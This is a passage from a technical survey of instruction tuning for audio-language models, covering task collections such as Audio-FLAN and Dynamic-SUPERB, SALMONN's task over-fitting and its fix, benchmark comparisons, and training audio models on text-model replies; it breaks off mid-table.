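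Simulation works only when the developer already has the answer. Software can add traffic noise to a voice, but it can't reliably make a calm voice sound angry. Some music tasks are also hard to simulate. Xue and colleagues say that continuing a piece from a description, or composing a song from lyrics, may require someone to pair music with text by hand, or a music model to generate new pieces. The answer to a repair task is a recording, so a model that writes only text can't train on it in this form.

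Xue and colleagues describe the collection but report no model trained on it, so their paper doesn't test whether training on its 80 audio tasks would help with unseen ones, as training on FLAN's 62 datasets did. The Audio-FLAN project page offers a subset of the data, with the rest planned for release in stages. The lead author's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists separate datasets for music and for other sound. Users must follow the licence of each original dataset.

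### Asking the research community for tasks

Dynamic-SUPERB, a benchmark for models that follow instructions about sound, has grown most like Super-NaturalInstructions. Its first version had 55 tasks. *DYNAMIC-SUPERB PHASE-2* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a public call for more. Between March and July 2024, the team received over 140 proposals and accepted more than 120, which brought the total to 180 tasks.

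A proposal had to explain the task and why it mattered, and name the datasets and their licences. An editor checked it for serious problems and for overlap with other proposals. The contributor then uploaded the data with several instructions, a scoring method and the best results any system had achieved, and revised the submission until the editors accepted it.

Huang and colleagues print a sample proposal that shows how a contributor can add a task without new labelling by hand. In this task, the model receives a spoken sentence and has to give the part of speech of each word. The contributor took recordings that already had transcripts, kept sentences of 10 to 15 words, and labelled the words with a program called Stanza, so nobody had to listen to the recordings. This method works because the answer depends only on the words, so it can't be used for a task about the speaker's mood.

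Other tasks are ones that few developers would think of, such as judging a cat's emotional state, telling the state of a beehive from its sound, and recognising fraudulent automated phone calls. Huang and colleagues say that earlier research had not explored some of the new tasks.

The call did little to ease the shortage of training tasks, however, because all 180 tasks are for testing only. Huang and colleagues did not supply training data because developers already train on such different data that a common set would not make the comparison fair, and because the benchmark is meant for models that can do a task without being tuned for it. A developer could build training sets for the same tasks, but would have to find the recordings and check their licences again.

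### Emotion in SALMONN's training data

The number of tasks in a collection does not measure how much training each one gets. *SALMONN* lists the data used to instruction-tune its audio-language model on twelve tasks. The shares below are calculated from the sum of the rows, which is slightly more than the paper's rounded total of 2.3 million.

| Task | Hours | Examples | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
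| Deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker | 1,200 | 520,000 | 22% |
| Speech recognition | 1,180 | 480,000 | 20% |
| Questions about sounds | 890 | 318,000 | 13% |
| Translation from English speech to Chinese text | 430 | 290,000 | 12% |
| Identifying individual speech sounds | 960 | 280,000 | 12% |
| Questions about speech | 960 | 280,000 | 12% |
| Recognising overlapping speech | 260 | 64,000 | 2.7% |
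| Describing sounds | 154 | 52,000 | 2.2% |
| Questions about music | 403 | 48,000 | 2.0% |
| Recognising the speaker's gender | 100 | 28,000 | 1.2% |
| Recognising emotion | 5 | 4,000 | 0.17% |
| Describing music | 14 | 3,000 | 0.13% |

About one in 600 examples is for emotion recognition, and there are 120 transcription examples for each of these. The imbalance was even greater over all of training, because an earlier stage had trained the model only on speech recognition and describing sounds.

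The hours in the table add up to about 6,600, but *SALMONN* gives a total of about 4,400, which counts recordings that appear in more than one row only once. LibriSpeech, a set of read English with transcripts, supplies recordings for four of the tasks. A transcript makes it easy to get several tasks out of one recording, whereas the five hours of emotional speech had to come from a dataset made for that purpose.

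A developer could give emotion recognition more weight by applying FLAN's mixing limit of 3,000 examples to each task. Each task would get about a twelfth of the training. In a run of 2.3 million examples, the model would train on each emotional recording about 48 times and would never train on most of the speaker recordings. This would stop the large tasks from crowding out the small one but add no new voices or situations.

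### Where the extra cost comes from

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues give a price or labelling time per task, so their costs can't be compared directly. But the length of the recordings sets a minimum labelling time for audio. The emotion examples in *SALMONN* average 4.5 seconds, so matching the 480,000 speech recognition examples would take 600 hours of emotional speech. If three people labelled each recording, a reasonable precaution when the answer is a matter of judgement, they would spend a total of 1,800 hours just playing the recordings once. That is 45 forty-hour weeks for one person, not counting time to choose a label or listen again.

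Reading a short film review takes about as long as playing one of these clips, so listening time alone doesn't explain the difference. Text often comes with something that can serve as a label, such as a reviewer's star rating or a news article's headline, but people seldom publish a recording with a note of how the speaker felt. Some audio tasks also require a trained ear. Nearly anyone can check whether a statement about sharks contains an answer, but few people can name the chords in a song or the playing techniques of a Chinese fiddle. Audio-FLAN's dataset for the fiddle techniques has only 4.3 hours of music.

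Existing labels are not always good enough either. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), which describes an audio-language model, reports that open datasets for understanding audio have errors in their labels and too little variety in their tasks. Its developers used a language model to clean and extend the data.

Licences limit what a team can reuse. Huang and colleagues accepted only datasets whose licences allow others to modify and redistribute them, so they replaced some datasets from older benchmarks. Privacy is also harder to protect in audio than in text. A developer can remove names from a transcript, but a voice can identify a person by itself, and the speaker-matching tasks in these collections rely on this. Disguising the voice may remove the information a model needs to recognise age, accent or emotion. The problem is probably worst for medical tasks, such as those on stuttering and voice disorders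 in Dynamic-SUPERB.

Tasks answered in sound also require a model that can generate audio. A model such as SALMONN, which outputs only text, could use at most 51 of Audio-FLAN's 80 tasks unless the others were rewritten. A model that does generate audio may need longer training to do it well. *UALM* (2025) trained one model both to understand and to generate audio, and found that understanding converged much faster than generation. This result comes from one model, and the difference could be smaller with another design.

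Scoring is also harder for audio. Super-NaturalInstructions could use ROUGE-L throughout, but even the text answers in Dynamic-SUPERB needed several scoring methods. GPT-4o judged the answers to classification tasks and agreed with human judges on 148 of 150. It also extracted numbers from longer answers, matching people on 138 of 150. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark still lacks a full set of speech-generation tasks. Its speech-quality tasks involve detecting noise or echoes, but none involves removing them.

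Finally, someone has to think of the task. A collection converted from existing datasets covers only what earlier researchers decided to label. For text, developers can find some of the missing kinds of task by looking through the requests and answers that people constantly write down. Far fewer people write down what they would ask about a recording. The call for Dynamic-SUPERB helped because specialists in phonetics, music or animal sounds know which questions people in their field ask.

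### More examples or finer tasks

Having many examples of each audio task may not make up for having few tasks. Audio-FLAN has about 1.4 million examples per task on average, while Super-NaturalInstructions has 3,106. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the score on new tasks stopped rising at 64 examples per task. If audio worked the same way, 5,120 examples would be enough for all 80 Audio-FLAN tasks, and the other 108 million would not improve performance on unseen tasks.

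The theorem of Maurer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The table shows the theorem's simplified bound, 1/√n + 1/√m with both constants set to 1, for n tasks with m examples each.

| Collection | Tasks | Examples per task | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 | 3,106 | 0.043 |
| Audio-FLAN | 80 | 1.36 million | 0.113 |
| Audio-FLAN with ten times the examples | 80 | 13.6 million | 0.112 |
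| Twice the tasks, same number of examples in total | 160 | 678,000 | 0.080 |

The real constants are unknown and would differ between text and sound, so only the comparison among the three audio rows means much.

The figure of 64 probably doesn't apply directly to audio, though, because the T5 model in that experiment had already learned language from text and needed the examples mainly to learn how to use an instruction. An audio-language model also has to learn what the encoder's vectors mean, and 64 recordings are unlikely to teach it what anger sounds like across different voices and languages. Large numbers of examples therefore help an audio model in a way they didn't help T5, by teaching it to recognise the properties its training tasks cover. There is less reason to expect them to help with a property that no training task covers.

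Developers have recently expanded their data mainly by creating new questions and captions for recordings they already have. *Music Flamingo* (2025) turned existing captioning and classification datasets into questions and answers, using the same set of prompts for each task. *PianoBench* (2026) reports that developers of the better-documented models commonly produce music data by having a language model write captions and questions from existing captions, metadata and measured properties of the recording. Developers of many of the strongest open models disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to count the tasks. Some of the new data does go beyond familiar tasks. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) accepts recordings of up to 30 minutes and trains its model to link each step of its reasoning to a point in time, which short clips with a single label could not teach.

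Another way to raise the task count is to split existing tasks more finely. Dynamic-SUPERB's results list noise detection eight times, once for each combination of two speech datasets and four kinds of noise. Echo detection appears six times, for two datasets and three room sizes, and one dataset of read speech appears eight times, once per language. Xue and colleagues count 33 tasks in the first version of the benchmark, while Huang and colleagues count 55. Text collections also split tasks this way. The test tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions include eight sets of word analogies from one source and at least 19 tasks built from XCOPA, a multilingual test of cause and effect.

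Much of the apparent gap between text and audio comes from this kind of counting. Super-NaturalInstructions has 20 times as many tasks as Audio-FLAN, but its 76 task types are only about three times Audio-FLAN's 23 broad categories. Those 23 also include some repetition, because there are separate categories for describing speech, music and other sounds.

Splitting can still be useful if it changes what the model has to do, as reversed tasks did in the Flan Collection. Comparing the tempo of two pieces, or finding the instrument that plays on a particular beat, also meets this condition. Detecting music behind a second speaker does not, because it requires the same judgement as detecting it behind the first.

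If scores in audio also rise by a fixed amount with each doubling of the number of tasks, adding 80 tasks to Audio-FLAN would raise scores as much as adding 1,616 to Super-NaturalInstructions. None of these studies measured that amount for audio, and it would depend on which tasks a developer chose. Software could produce 80 more versions of noise detection in a few days, but they would probably add little. A few tasks about how people speak would require months of listening, but they would cover what transcripts leave out.

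## How audio models trained on few tasks fail at new ones

After instruction tuning on twelve tasks, SALMONN often responded to other tasks with a transcript or a short description of the sound, whatever the instruction asked for. *SALMONN* gives an early and clear diagnosis of this problem, which it calls task over-fitting. The tuned model answers a new request as if it were one of its training tasks. SALMONN is built on Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that could already follow written instructions, so training on audio had hidden an ability the system started with.

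### Three levels of test

The developers sorted their test tasks by how far they were from the training.

| Level | Tasks | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight tasks from the training list, such as transcription | What it practised |
| 2 | Translating speech into German or Japanese, extracting keywords, answering a spoken question, finding details such as a time in a spoken request | A new use of the speaker's words |
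| 3 | Writing a story based on a recording, answering a spoken question from the background sound | A new use of words and other sounds together |

In one recording for the third level, a man asks "Can you guess where I am right now?" over gunfire and explosions, and a transcript of his question doesn't contain the answer.

For four of the tasks, the developers also measured how often the model attempted the task at all. For spoken questions and requests, they counted an output as a failure if it nearly matched the speaker's words. A story counted as an attempt only if it had at least 50 words. For questions about background sound, GPT-3.5 judged whether the output was an attempt to answer. The table compares the model before and after a short extra stage of training, described below.

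| Task | Attempted, before | Attempted, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken questions | 29% | 98% | 19% | 41% |
| Details in a spoken request | 77% | 99% | 33% | 41% |
| Stories | 0% | 100% | | |
| Questions about background sound | 4% | 73% | 2% | 50% |

Some new tasks worked without the extra stage. SALMONN's training included translation only into Chinese, but it scored 19.7 BLEU for German and 22.0 for Japanese. Transcribing the speech with Whisper and giving the transcript to Vicuna scored only 16.5 and 15.6. On keyword extraction, SALMONN was about as accurate as this two-step method. The failures were worst on tasks where the correct output looked least like a transcript or a caption.

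### Why a transcript can beat the right answer

The paper's explanation uses Bayes' rule. If X is the recording, I the instruction and Y a possible output, then

P(Y | X, I) = P(Y | X) · P(I | Y, X) / P(I | X)

The first factor, P(Y | X), is the probability of the output given the recording alone. The second is higher when the instruction fits the output. The denominator is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable.

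Suppose someone asks aloud for the name of the highest mountain, and the written instruction is to answer the question. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only two outputs are possible. These numbers are invented:

| | Transcript | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y \| X) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| P(I \| Y, X) | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.0198 | 0.0040 |
| P(Y \| X, I) | 83% | 17% |

The instruction favours the answer by 20 to 1, but the model's habit favours the transcript by 99 to 1. If the first row were 0.80 for the transcript and 0.20 for the answer, the products would be 0.016 and 0.080, and the answer would have a probability of 83%.

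The developers say P(Y | X) became so narrow partly because the instructions and responses in audio training were simpler and less varied than those in Vicuna's text training. The other reason they give is that transcription and sound description, unlike open questions, leave little choice of output for a given recording.

They checked this by measuring the probabilities of particular outputs. SALMONN gave captions a higher probability than stories, both with no instruction and when the instruction asked for a story. Stories overtook captions only during the extra training. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Bayes' rule holds for any probabilities, so the same failure could occur if the model's output depended too little on the instruction, which would make the second factor nearly equal for every output.

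### A cure with twelve stories

SALMONN's audio training froze Vicuna's weights and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to learn a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + s·ΔW, where ΔW is the learned correction and s is a scaling factor, normally 4. Lowering s brings the language model closer to the original Vicuna.

When s was reduced to about half its normal value, the model suddenly began to answer questions and write stories, but its performance on the trained tasks dropped considerably. The developers therefore used the model with a reduced s to write twelve stories about audio clips, then trained SALMONN on them for twelve steps, one story at a time. They call this activation tuning, and it produced the "after" figures above. Transcription of LibriSpeech stayed the same, but the word error rate on GigaSpeech, a more varied collection, rose from 9.1% to 10.0%, and one score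 for describing sounds fell from 47.6 to 40.3.

They also tried other kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Stories attempted |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Stories about recordings | 100% |
| The same stories, with the projector frozen | 100% |
| Questions with long answers | 100% |
| Long transcripts | 0% |
| Stories based on text instead of audio | 3% |

Long transcripts had no effect, so length alone was not enough. Training on text didn't help either, probably because the habit was about what to do with a recording.

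Twelve examples can't have taught the system to write stories or recognise birdsong. Vicuna could already write, and the projector must already have been passing on which sounds occurred, because the fix worked without changing the projector. LIMA's 30 conversations had a similar effect. The result also suggests avoiding the problem by training only the projector and leaving the language model unchanged, as instruction-free alignment does.

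Even after training on the twelve stories, SALMONN answered only 41% of the spoken questions correctly, while Whisper and Vicuna together answered 77%. The developers suspect that the LoRA training made Vicuna lose some of its general knowledge. More importantly, none of the seven new tasks required the model to recognise a property of sound that its training had left out. The results from the twelve stories are therefore evidence about following instructions, but little evidence about whether such a model could recognise, say, sarcasm.

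### Properties lost before the language model

A model may also fail because the information it needs never reaches the language model. Training a projector only on transcription does not reward it for giving calm and angry voices different vectors when the words are the same. The projector's output is also limited in size. SALMONN's projector, for example, compresses 17 encoder vectors, about a third of a second of sound, into one. If the difference between calm and angry speech is lost in the projector, changing the instruction cannot recover it.

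A direct way to test this would be to train a simple classifier to tell the two voices apart, first from the encoder's vectors and then from the projector's. Lower accuracy on the projector's vectors would show that the projector had discarded the difference. SALMONN's results don't include this comparison, and the evidence from two other models is less direct because it mainly concerns the encoder.

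In *JASTIN*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that rates recordings according to written criteria. When they replaced its general audio encoder with one designed for speech and retrained the rest, its ratings of overall speech quality on one test matched human ratings as well as before. On sound effects, however, the average rank correlation with human ratings over four kinds of rating fell from 0.54 to 0.38. The speech encoder evidently gave the rest of the model less of the information it needed to judge other sounds.

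In *SpeechVerse*, Das, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a model that Amazon trained on eleven speech tasks. One used only the last layer of its encoder, and the other used a weighted mix of all the layers. The version with mixed layers scored higher on emotion recognition (65.1 versus 62.0) but made more transcription errors, with a word error rate of 6.7% versus 4.7% on the harder LibriSpeech test. Das and colleagues credit the mix of layers for the improvement on emotion and similar tasks. But the two versions also used different encoders, so the comparison can't show whether the mix caused the improvement.

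### Answers that ignore the recording

In task over-fitting, the output depends on the recording but too little on the instruction. A model can also have the opposite problem and rely too little on the recording. For the training question "What is the dog doing?", "barking" is a good guess without any sound. A model that trains on many such questions can lower its loss by learning P(Y | I), the usual answer to each question, so using the recording reduces the loss by less. SALMONN's training may have encouraged this, because a language model wrote many of its questions from captions and transcripts, and the published prompts didn't require questions whose answers were hard to guess.

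The direct test of whether a model uses the sound is to keep the question and replace the recording with silence or a different recording. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model isn't using the sound. A less direct sign is an answer that has the right form but is wrong about the recording.

Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, found many answers of that kind. Each instruction asks the model to describe how a person speaks, or sometimes only one aspect of it, such as emotion. Language models then score the description on whether it follows the instruction and on whether it agrees with recorded facts about the speaker's gender, accent, pitch, speed and emotion. In a check with thirteen listeners, the majority agreed with these judges on 86% of pairs.

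| Model | Agreement with the facts (1–10) | Following the instruction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.88 | 8.21 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4.99 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.75 | 7.99 |
| MOSS-Audio | 6.32 | 8.82 |
| SALMONN | 4.68 | 7.50 |
| SALMONN, trained on six kinds of description | 7.35 | 8.62 |

Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 followed instructions well but was often wrong about the voice. A model would get similar scores whether it ignored the recording and guessed a plausible description or used the recording and misjudged it, so the benchmark can't be used to distinguish the two.

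Training SALMONN on descriptions of speaking style much improved its agreement with the facts. On podcasts and YouTube recordings from another collection, however, the trained version scored 6.30 and the untrained one 6.28. Some of the first gain may therefore have come from learning the training collection's voices and recording conditions, or which facts its descriptions tend to mention.

### Results across many tasks

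Huang and colleagues tested several models on the 180 tasks of Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2, and none did well on all of them. SALMONN was good at transcribing English and Qwen2-Audio at recognising emotion, but neither did as well across the wider range of speech recognition and paralinguistics tasks. More encouragingly, some speech models did better than music models on certain music tasks, which suggests that training on one kind of sound can help with another.

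These results measure breadth more than generalisation, because a good score may come from a task that a model had practised.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models*, counted how many training examples matched each of their 29 test tasks. They trained Kimi-Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 4.5 million examples. A language model labelled every example with the properties involved, such as gender or pitch, and its structure, such as a comparison between two recordings. Seven of the 29 test tasks had no training example with the same properties and structure. When a match also had to have the same form of task, 18 had none. For example, no training task asked the model to find the longer of two recordings and then identify its language.

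The next table uses the strict standard. Each score is a version's result as a percentage of the best result among the compared systems, averaged over tasks, so it does not show how often the version was right.

| Version of Kimi-Audio | Tasks with over 1,000 matches | Tasks with 1 to 1,000 | Tasks with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 64.8 | 28.2 | 61.4 |
| Small LoRA correction | 93.5 | 96.1 | 89.0 |
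| Large LoRA correction | 93.9 | 91.1 | 82.4 |
| LoRA correction generated from the instruction | 98.2 | 99.5 | 98.1 |

Ordinary training clearly helped with task forms that were missing from the data. A larger correction, with about twenty times as many trainable weights, did slightly better on familiar forms but worse on new ones. Similarly, a weaker correction in SALMONN improved performance on new tasks but reduced it on old ones.

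In the last version, a second network produced a different LoRA correction for each instruction. This raised accuracy from 76.3% to 88.0% on judging whether two speakers had the same gender. When Guo and colleagues gave the second network a nonsense sentence but left the real instruction in the main prompt, accuracy fell to 63.2%, so the gain depended on matching the correction to the instruction.

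Kimi-Audio also had SALMONN's original problem. When asked to translate speech, it often returned a transcript in the original language, and its BLEU score for Chinese-to-English translation was zero.

### New wordings and new properties

A model can fail at an unseen task because it misinterprets the request or because it can't recognise the property the request asks about. These failures need different remedies. Some experiments can distinguish them by changing the wording of the request while keeping the recordings the same.

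In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) tuned Audio Flamingo 3 on three tasks: identifying emotions, the purpose of banking requests, and the function of a remark in a conversation. Every prompt defined each category in words. On four held-out datasets, the model scored 0.772 out of 1 with the usual category names, 0.449 with arbitrary strings in their place, and 0.165 when the names were swapped so that each had another category's definition. The audio was the same each time, so the model must have been relying on the names and making little use of the definitions.

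Giving the categories new random names in every training example raised these two scores to 0.663 and 0.522. Adding one worked example per category brought no further gain. Tuning on more tasks also seemed to help, but unevenly. With arbitrary names, ordinary instruction tuning scored 0.369 after one task, 0.341 after two and 0.449 after three. However, these held-out datasets are not new types of task by FLAN's standard. Three contain banking requests with a different accent or in a different language, and the fourth contains emotions in singing.

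Zhang and colleagues found another failure related to wording when they varied the instructions for JASTIN. They trained the three versions below on the same recordings. The speech test used the exact description from the first version's training, while the music test was new to all three. Scores are correlations with the reference ratings.

| Instructions in training | Speech production quality | Overall music quality |
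|---|---|---|
| One fixed description per task | 0.718 | 0.148 |
| Templates with different and reversed scales | 0.004 | −0.684 |
| The same templates, with many paraphrases | 0.699 | 0.685 |

On music, the second version's correlation is almost the same size as the third's but has the opposite sign. It apparently distinguished good from bad about as well but reversed the scale. This kind of failure is relatively easy to fix because a language model can write paraphrases cheaply.

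Speaking speed is harder to judge. After JASTIN was trained with varied wording on all its data, its ratings of whether speech was too fast or too slow had a correlation of only 0.05 with the correct ratings. Qwen3-Omni reached 0.08, and two of Google's Gemini models reached between 0.20 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues think that current models don't capture fine timing well enough. The result doesn't show whether the encoder, the projector or the language model is responsible, but rephrasing the question seems unlikely to help.

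SpeechVerse has the best results on unseen tasks, and they fit this distinction. New wordings hardly affected its performance on trained tasks. Its word error rate for transcription was 6.8% with a familiar prompt and 7.1% and 6.8% with two new ones, and its accent recognition score stayed between 60.0 and 60.7. On a new task, sorting recordings into five subjects such as healthcare and travel, it was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This rose to 62.0% when Das and colleagues described each subject in the prompt and allowed only the listed answers. The same changes raised accuracy on unseen kinds of spoken request from 51.7% to 70.2% on one dataset and from 54.9% to 75.9% on another.

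SpeechVerse had several advantages over SALMONN. Its language model, Flan-T5, had already been instruction-tuned on many text tasks. Das and colleagues also wrote at least 15 prompts for each audio task and added varied text requests with the inputs read aloud by a synthetic voice. They didn't test these advantages separately, so it is unclear which mattered most. But every unseen task they scored depends on what the speaker says, so a text model could do it from a transcript. The tasks about how a voice sounds, such as emotion and accent, were all in the training data.

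### Current models

The best recent models are much less sensitive to wording. Chandra and colleagues wrote 36 new instructions, from ordinary requests to strict data formats. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 7.26 out of 10 for following instructions that asked for a narrative, but 3.34 for following those that asked it to fill in labelled fields. MOSS-Audio, a newer open model, scored at least 8.0 with every kind of format. Its descriptions were still much less factually accurate than the reference captions, which scored 9.48.

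Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, a strong proprietary model from Alibaba, without further training. It did well on most of the 29 tasks, including those that combine several steps. Its training data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks were new to it. Comparing its results on tasks that judge one recording with its results on tasks that compare two reveals two of its weaknesses.

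| Property | Identified in one recording | Same or different in two |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 100% | 92.5% |
| Gender | 97.6% | 57.7% |
| Emotion | 59.2% | 50.5% |

If the model judged each speaker's gender separately and then compared the results, it would be right when both judgements were correct or both were wrong. At 97.6% accuracy per speaker, that would be 0.976² + 0.024², or about 95% of pairs. Its actual accuracy was 57.7%, because it answered "different" for 84% of same-gender pairs. The model could recognise a speaker's gender but failed to use it in this comparison, although it compared pitch and length correctly in over 90% of cases.

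The model already struggled to identify which of seven emotions a single recording expressed. Better instructions might fix the gender comparison, but they can't help when the model doesn't recognise an emotion.

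## Using a text model to supply the training targets

People have labelled few recordings for any given task, but many come with a caption or a few labels. A language model can turn these captions and labels into questions and answers, so people don't have to invent the tasks. Developers can also leave out the questions and train the audio model to reply to a sound as a text model replies to a written description of that sound.

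### Questions written by a model that cannot hear

The first method began with text. *Self-Instruct* (2022) explains that people find it hard to write large amounts of instruction data, because inventing tasks takes creativity and solving them takes expertise. It therefore has a pretrained language model do both. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) summarises the loop, which starts with a pool of 175 handwritten instructions. The model writes new tasks, a filter removes poor or repetitive ones, and the rest join the pool. Developers then tune the model on the result. Alpaca's developers used the same loop but had one of OpenAI's models write the requests and answers.

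For audio, the text model writes questions and answers from a caption or labels, and developers pair them with the recording. Some of SALMONN's training questions were made this way, as were those of LTU, another early audio-language model. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a suitable description. A woman says "If not me, then who?", and the labels list a sad tone, slow speech, very low volume, normal pitch and a length of three seconds. The table shows questions a text model could write about this clip.

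| Question | What the description offers |
|---|---|
| What does the speaker say? | Her words |
| How does she feel? | The label "sad" |
| How could a friend comfort her? | Enough for a plausible reply |
| Is the clip longer than ten seconds? | Its length |
| Which word does she stress? | Nothing |
| How old is she, and what is her accent? | Nothing |
| Is she in a small room or a large hall? | Nothing |

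A text model could write dozens of tasks from this one line, including translation and role play, so varied requests are easy to produce. But the tasks can only cover the properties of sound that the line mentions. It doesn't mention stress, which could matter here, since "If not *me*" may be an offer to help and "then *who*?" a demand for a name. If the text model generates a question about stress anyway, it has to make up the answer, and an audio model trained on made-up answers learns to guess.

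Machine-written questions don't prevent task over-fitting either. Lu and colleagues tested whether models followed instructions about the form of an answer, such as a length limit. LTU-AS, a version of LTU that also handles speech, did so 29% of the time, less than half as often as the text model it was built on. SALMONN did so 37% of the time. They attribute this to training on answers written by a different language model, because the audio model has to learn an unfamiliar style along with the sounds and loses some of its existing abilities.

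### The same reply to speech and its transcript

An audio model that has recognised the words in a spoken question should reply to the recording as a text model would reply to the transcript. Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023) based the training method in *AudioChatLlama* on this idea. They gave Llama-2-chat, a version of Llama-2 tuned for conversation, transcripts from an English audiobook collection of about 45,000 hours and saved its replies. They then froze the language model and trained an audio encoder, with a projection layer on top, so that the model would give the same replies to the recordings.

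Most of these transcripts are fragments of books, so they make odd prompts. The model responded to a sentence about Raniero and his wife Francesca by repeating the facts and asking whether the user wanted to know more about the family. It responded to the closing words of an old letter by refusing to forge a signature. These replies work as training targets even though they are useless as answers, because the aim is only for a recording to produce the same response as its transcript.

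The finished system could answer spoken questions, although no one had written any for its training. Fathullah and colleagues compared it with a speech recogniser that passed its transcript to the same language model. On 50 synthetic recordings where the recogniser got 37.5% of the words wrong, the system answered 52% of the questions correctly and the two-step method 40%, a difference of six questions. Where the recogniser made few errors, both methods scored 80%. The system could confuse names that sound alike. Asked about the historian Joseph Scaliger, it described the economist Joseph Schumpeter, although the recogniser had transcribed every word correctly.

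In *BLSP*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023) froze the encoder as well and trained only an adapter between the two models. To produce the targets, they instructed the text model to continue each transcript in fewer than 40 words. For comparison, they trained the same adapter to output the transcripts, using 100 wordings of the instruction to transcribe. That version scored zero on translation, sentiment and spoken commands. The version trained on continuations classified the sentiment of 76.0% of recordings correctly, about the same as the text model given perfect transcripts (75.0%).

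### From transcripts to descriptions

Training a model to match replies to transcripts doesn't teach it to use the speaker's tone or any other sound. Lu and colleagues therefore gave the text model fuller descriptions, like the one of the sad woman, which they assembled from the labels of 50 datasets. They paired each description with a prompt drawn at random from several thousand, such as a request to describe the clip or say where it was recorded. These prompts are still instructions, but they don't follow a fixed list of tasks with labelled answers.

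They also tested whether it matters which model writes the targets by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500,000 examples and varying only the source of the replies.

| Source of the replies | Speech tasks | Speech, sounds and music | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Llama model | 66.1 | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| The same Llama model, with one fixed prompt | 61.7 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
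| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters | 69.4 | 52.0 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 58.2 | 47.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | Training broke down | | |

After four passes through Qwen2.5's replies, Llama began to produce repetitive or meaningless text. The replies weren't bad, because Qwen2.5 did better when trained on them than Llama did when trained on its own. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch in style. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's replies were even less predictable to Llama than Qwen2.5's, and Llama still learned something from them. Replies from a larger Llama model worked about as well as Llama's own, so a closely related model may be good enough.

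In *AzeroS*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the prompts altogether. They compared three kinds of target on the same 3,500 hours of speech, testing each on VoiceBench, a set of spoken requests. A projector trained to produce transcripts scored 22.3. One trained on the text model's own replies to a request to repeat the transcript scored 57.9, and one trained on its replies to the transcript alone scored 68.7. The first two versions each trained on a single task, though, so the comparison doesn't show that leaving out instructions works better than using a broad mixture of them.

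In a second stage, they added labels for gender, age and emotion to the transcripts and trained another projector, connected to a voice encoder. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 30% to 83% for gender and from 35% to 64% for age. Zhou and colleagues, including Shao, extended the method from speech to music and other sounds in *Alignment Is All You Need*.

### The training procedure

Instruction-free alignment, as Zhou and colleagues apply it, has four steps:

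1. Take a recording x and its caption c.
2. Give c to a frozen language model without a question, and save its reply y.
3. Run x through a frozen encoder E and a projector P, which produces a sequence of vectors.
4. Give these vectors to the same language model in place of the caption, and adjust the projector to make y more probable.

With θ for the projector's weights, the loss for one recording is

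L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, P_θ(E(x)))

This is the next-token loss used in pretraining, except that the sound comes before the text and only θ can change.

One caption in their data describes a man's voice in the background while a vehicle engine runs, with no recognisable words. The language model replied that the clip "likely depicts the sound of a vehicle engine" and suggested a parking lot, driveway or garage as the setting. Suppose that, with an untrained projector, the model gives the word "engine" a probability of 0.001 at that point in the reply. The word then adds −log 0.001, or 6.9, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the word adds only 0.2. The simplest way to do this for thousands of clips is for the projector to turn engine noises into vectors that affect the language model much as the word "engine" does. A user can then ask "Is anyone speaking?",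 and the frozen model can answer as it would from the caption.

The procedure does involve some instruction, because the language model wrote the replies with a short system message to act as the listener. Training omitted this message, so the projector has to reproduce slightly different behaviour from what the caption alone would produce.

The next table compares the five systems. All of them froze the language model while connecting it to sound.

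| System | What the text model replied to | Trained part | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioChatLlama | Transcript | Encoder and projection layer | 45,000 hours |
| BLSP | Transcript and a request to continue it | Adapter | 8.8 million examples |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Description and a random prompt | Adapter with 131 million weights | 7,000 hours, 5 million examples |
| AzeroS | Transcript, later with voice labels | Two projectors with 24 million weights each | 26,000 hours |
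| Instruction-free alignment | Caption, or transcript with labels | Projector with 31 million weights (with Whisper) | 1,600 hours, 577,000 examples |

Training the last of these took about 46 hours on eight graphics processors.

### Scores against instruction-tuned models

Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of their system, one using Whisper as the encoder and the other using an encoder trained to recognise sounds in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips. The MMAU and MMAR benchmarks cover speech, music and other sounds, while MMSU covers only speech. MMAU-Pro is a harder test with a separate score for following instructions.

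| Model | Training examples | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU | MMAU-Pro | MMAU-Pro, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 2.3 million | 36.2 | 33.2 | 30.1 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | | 64.4 | | 59.3 | 46.6 | 42.3 |
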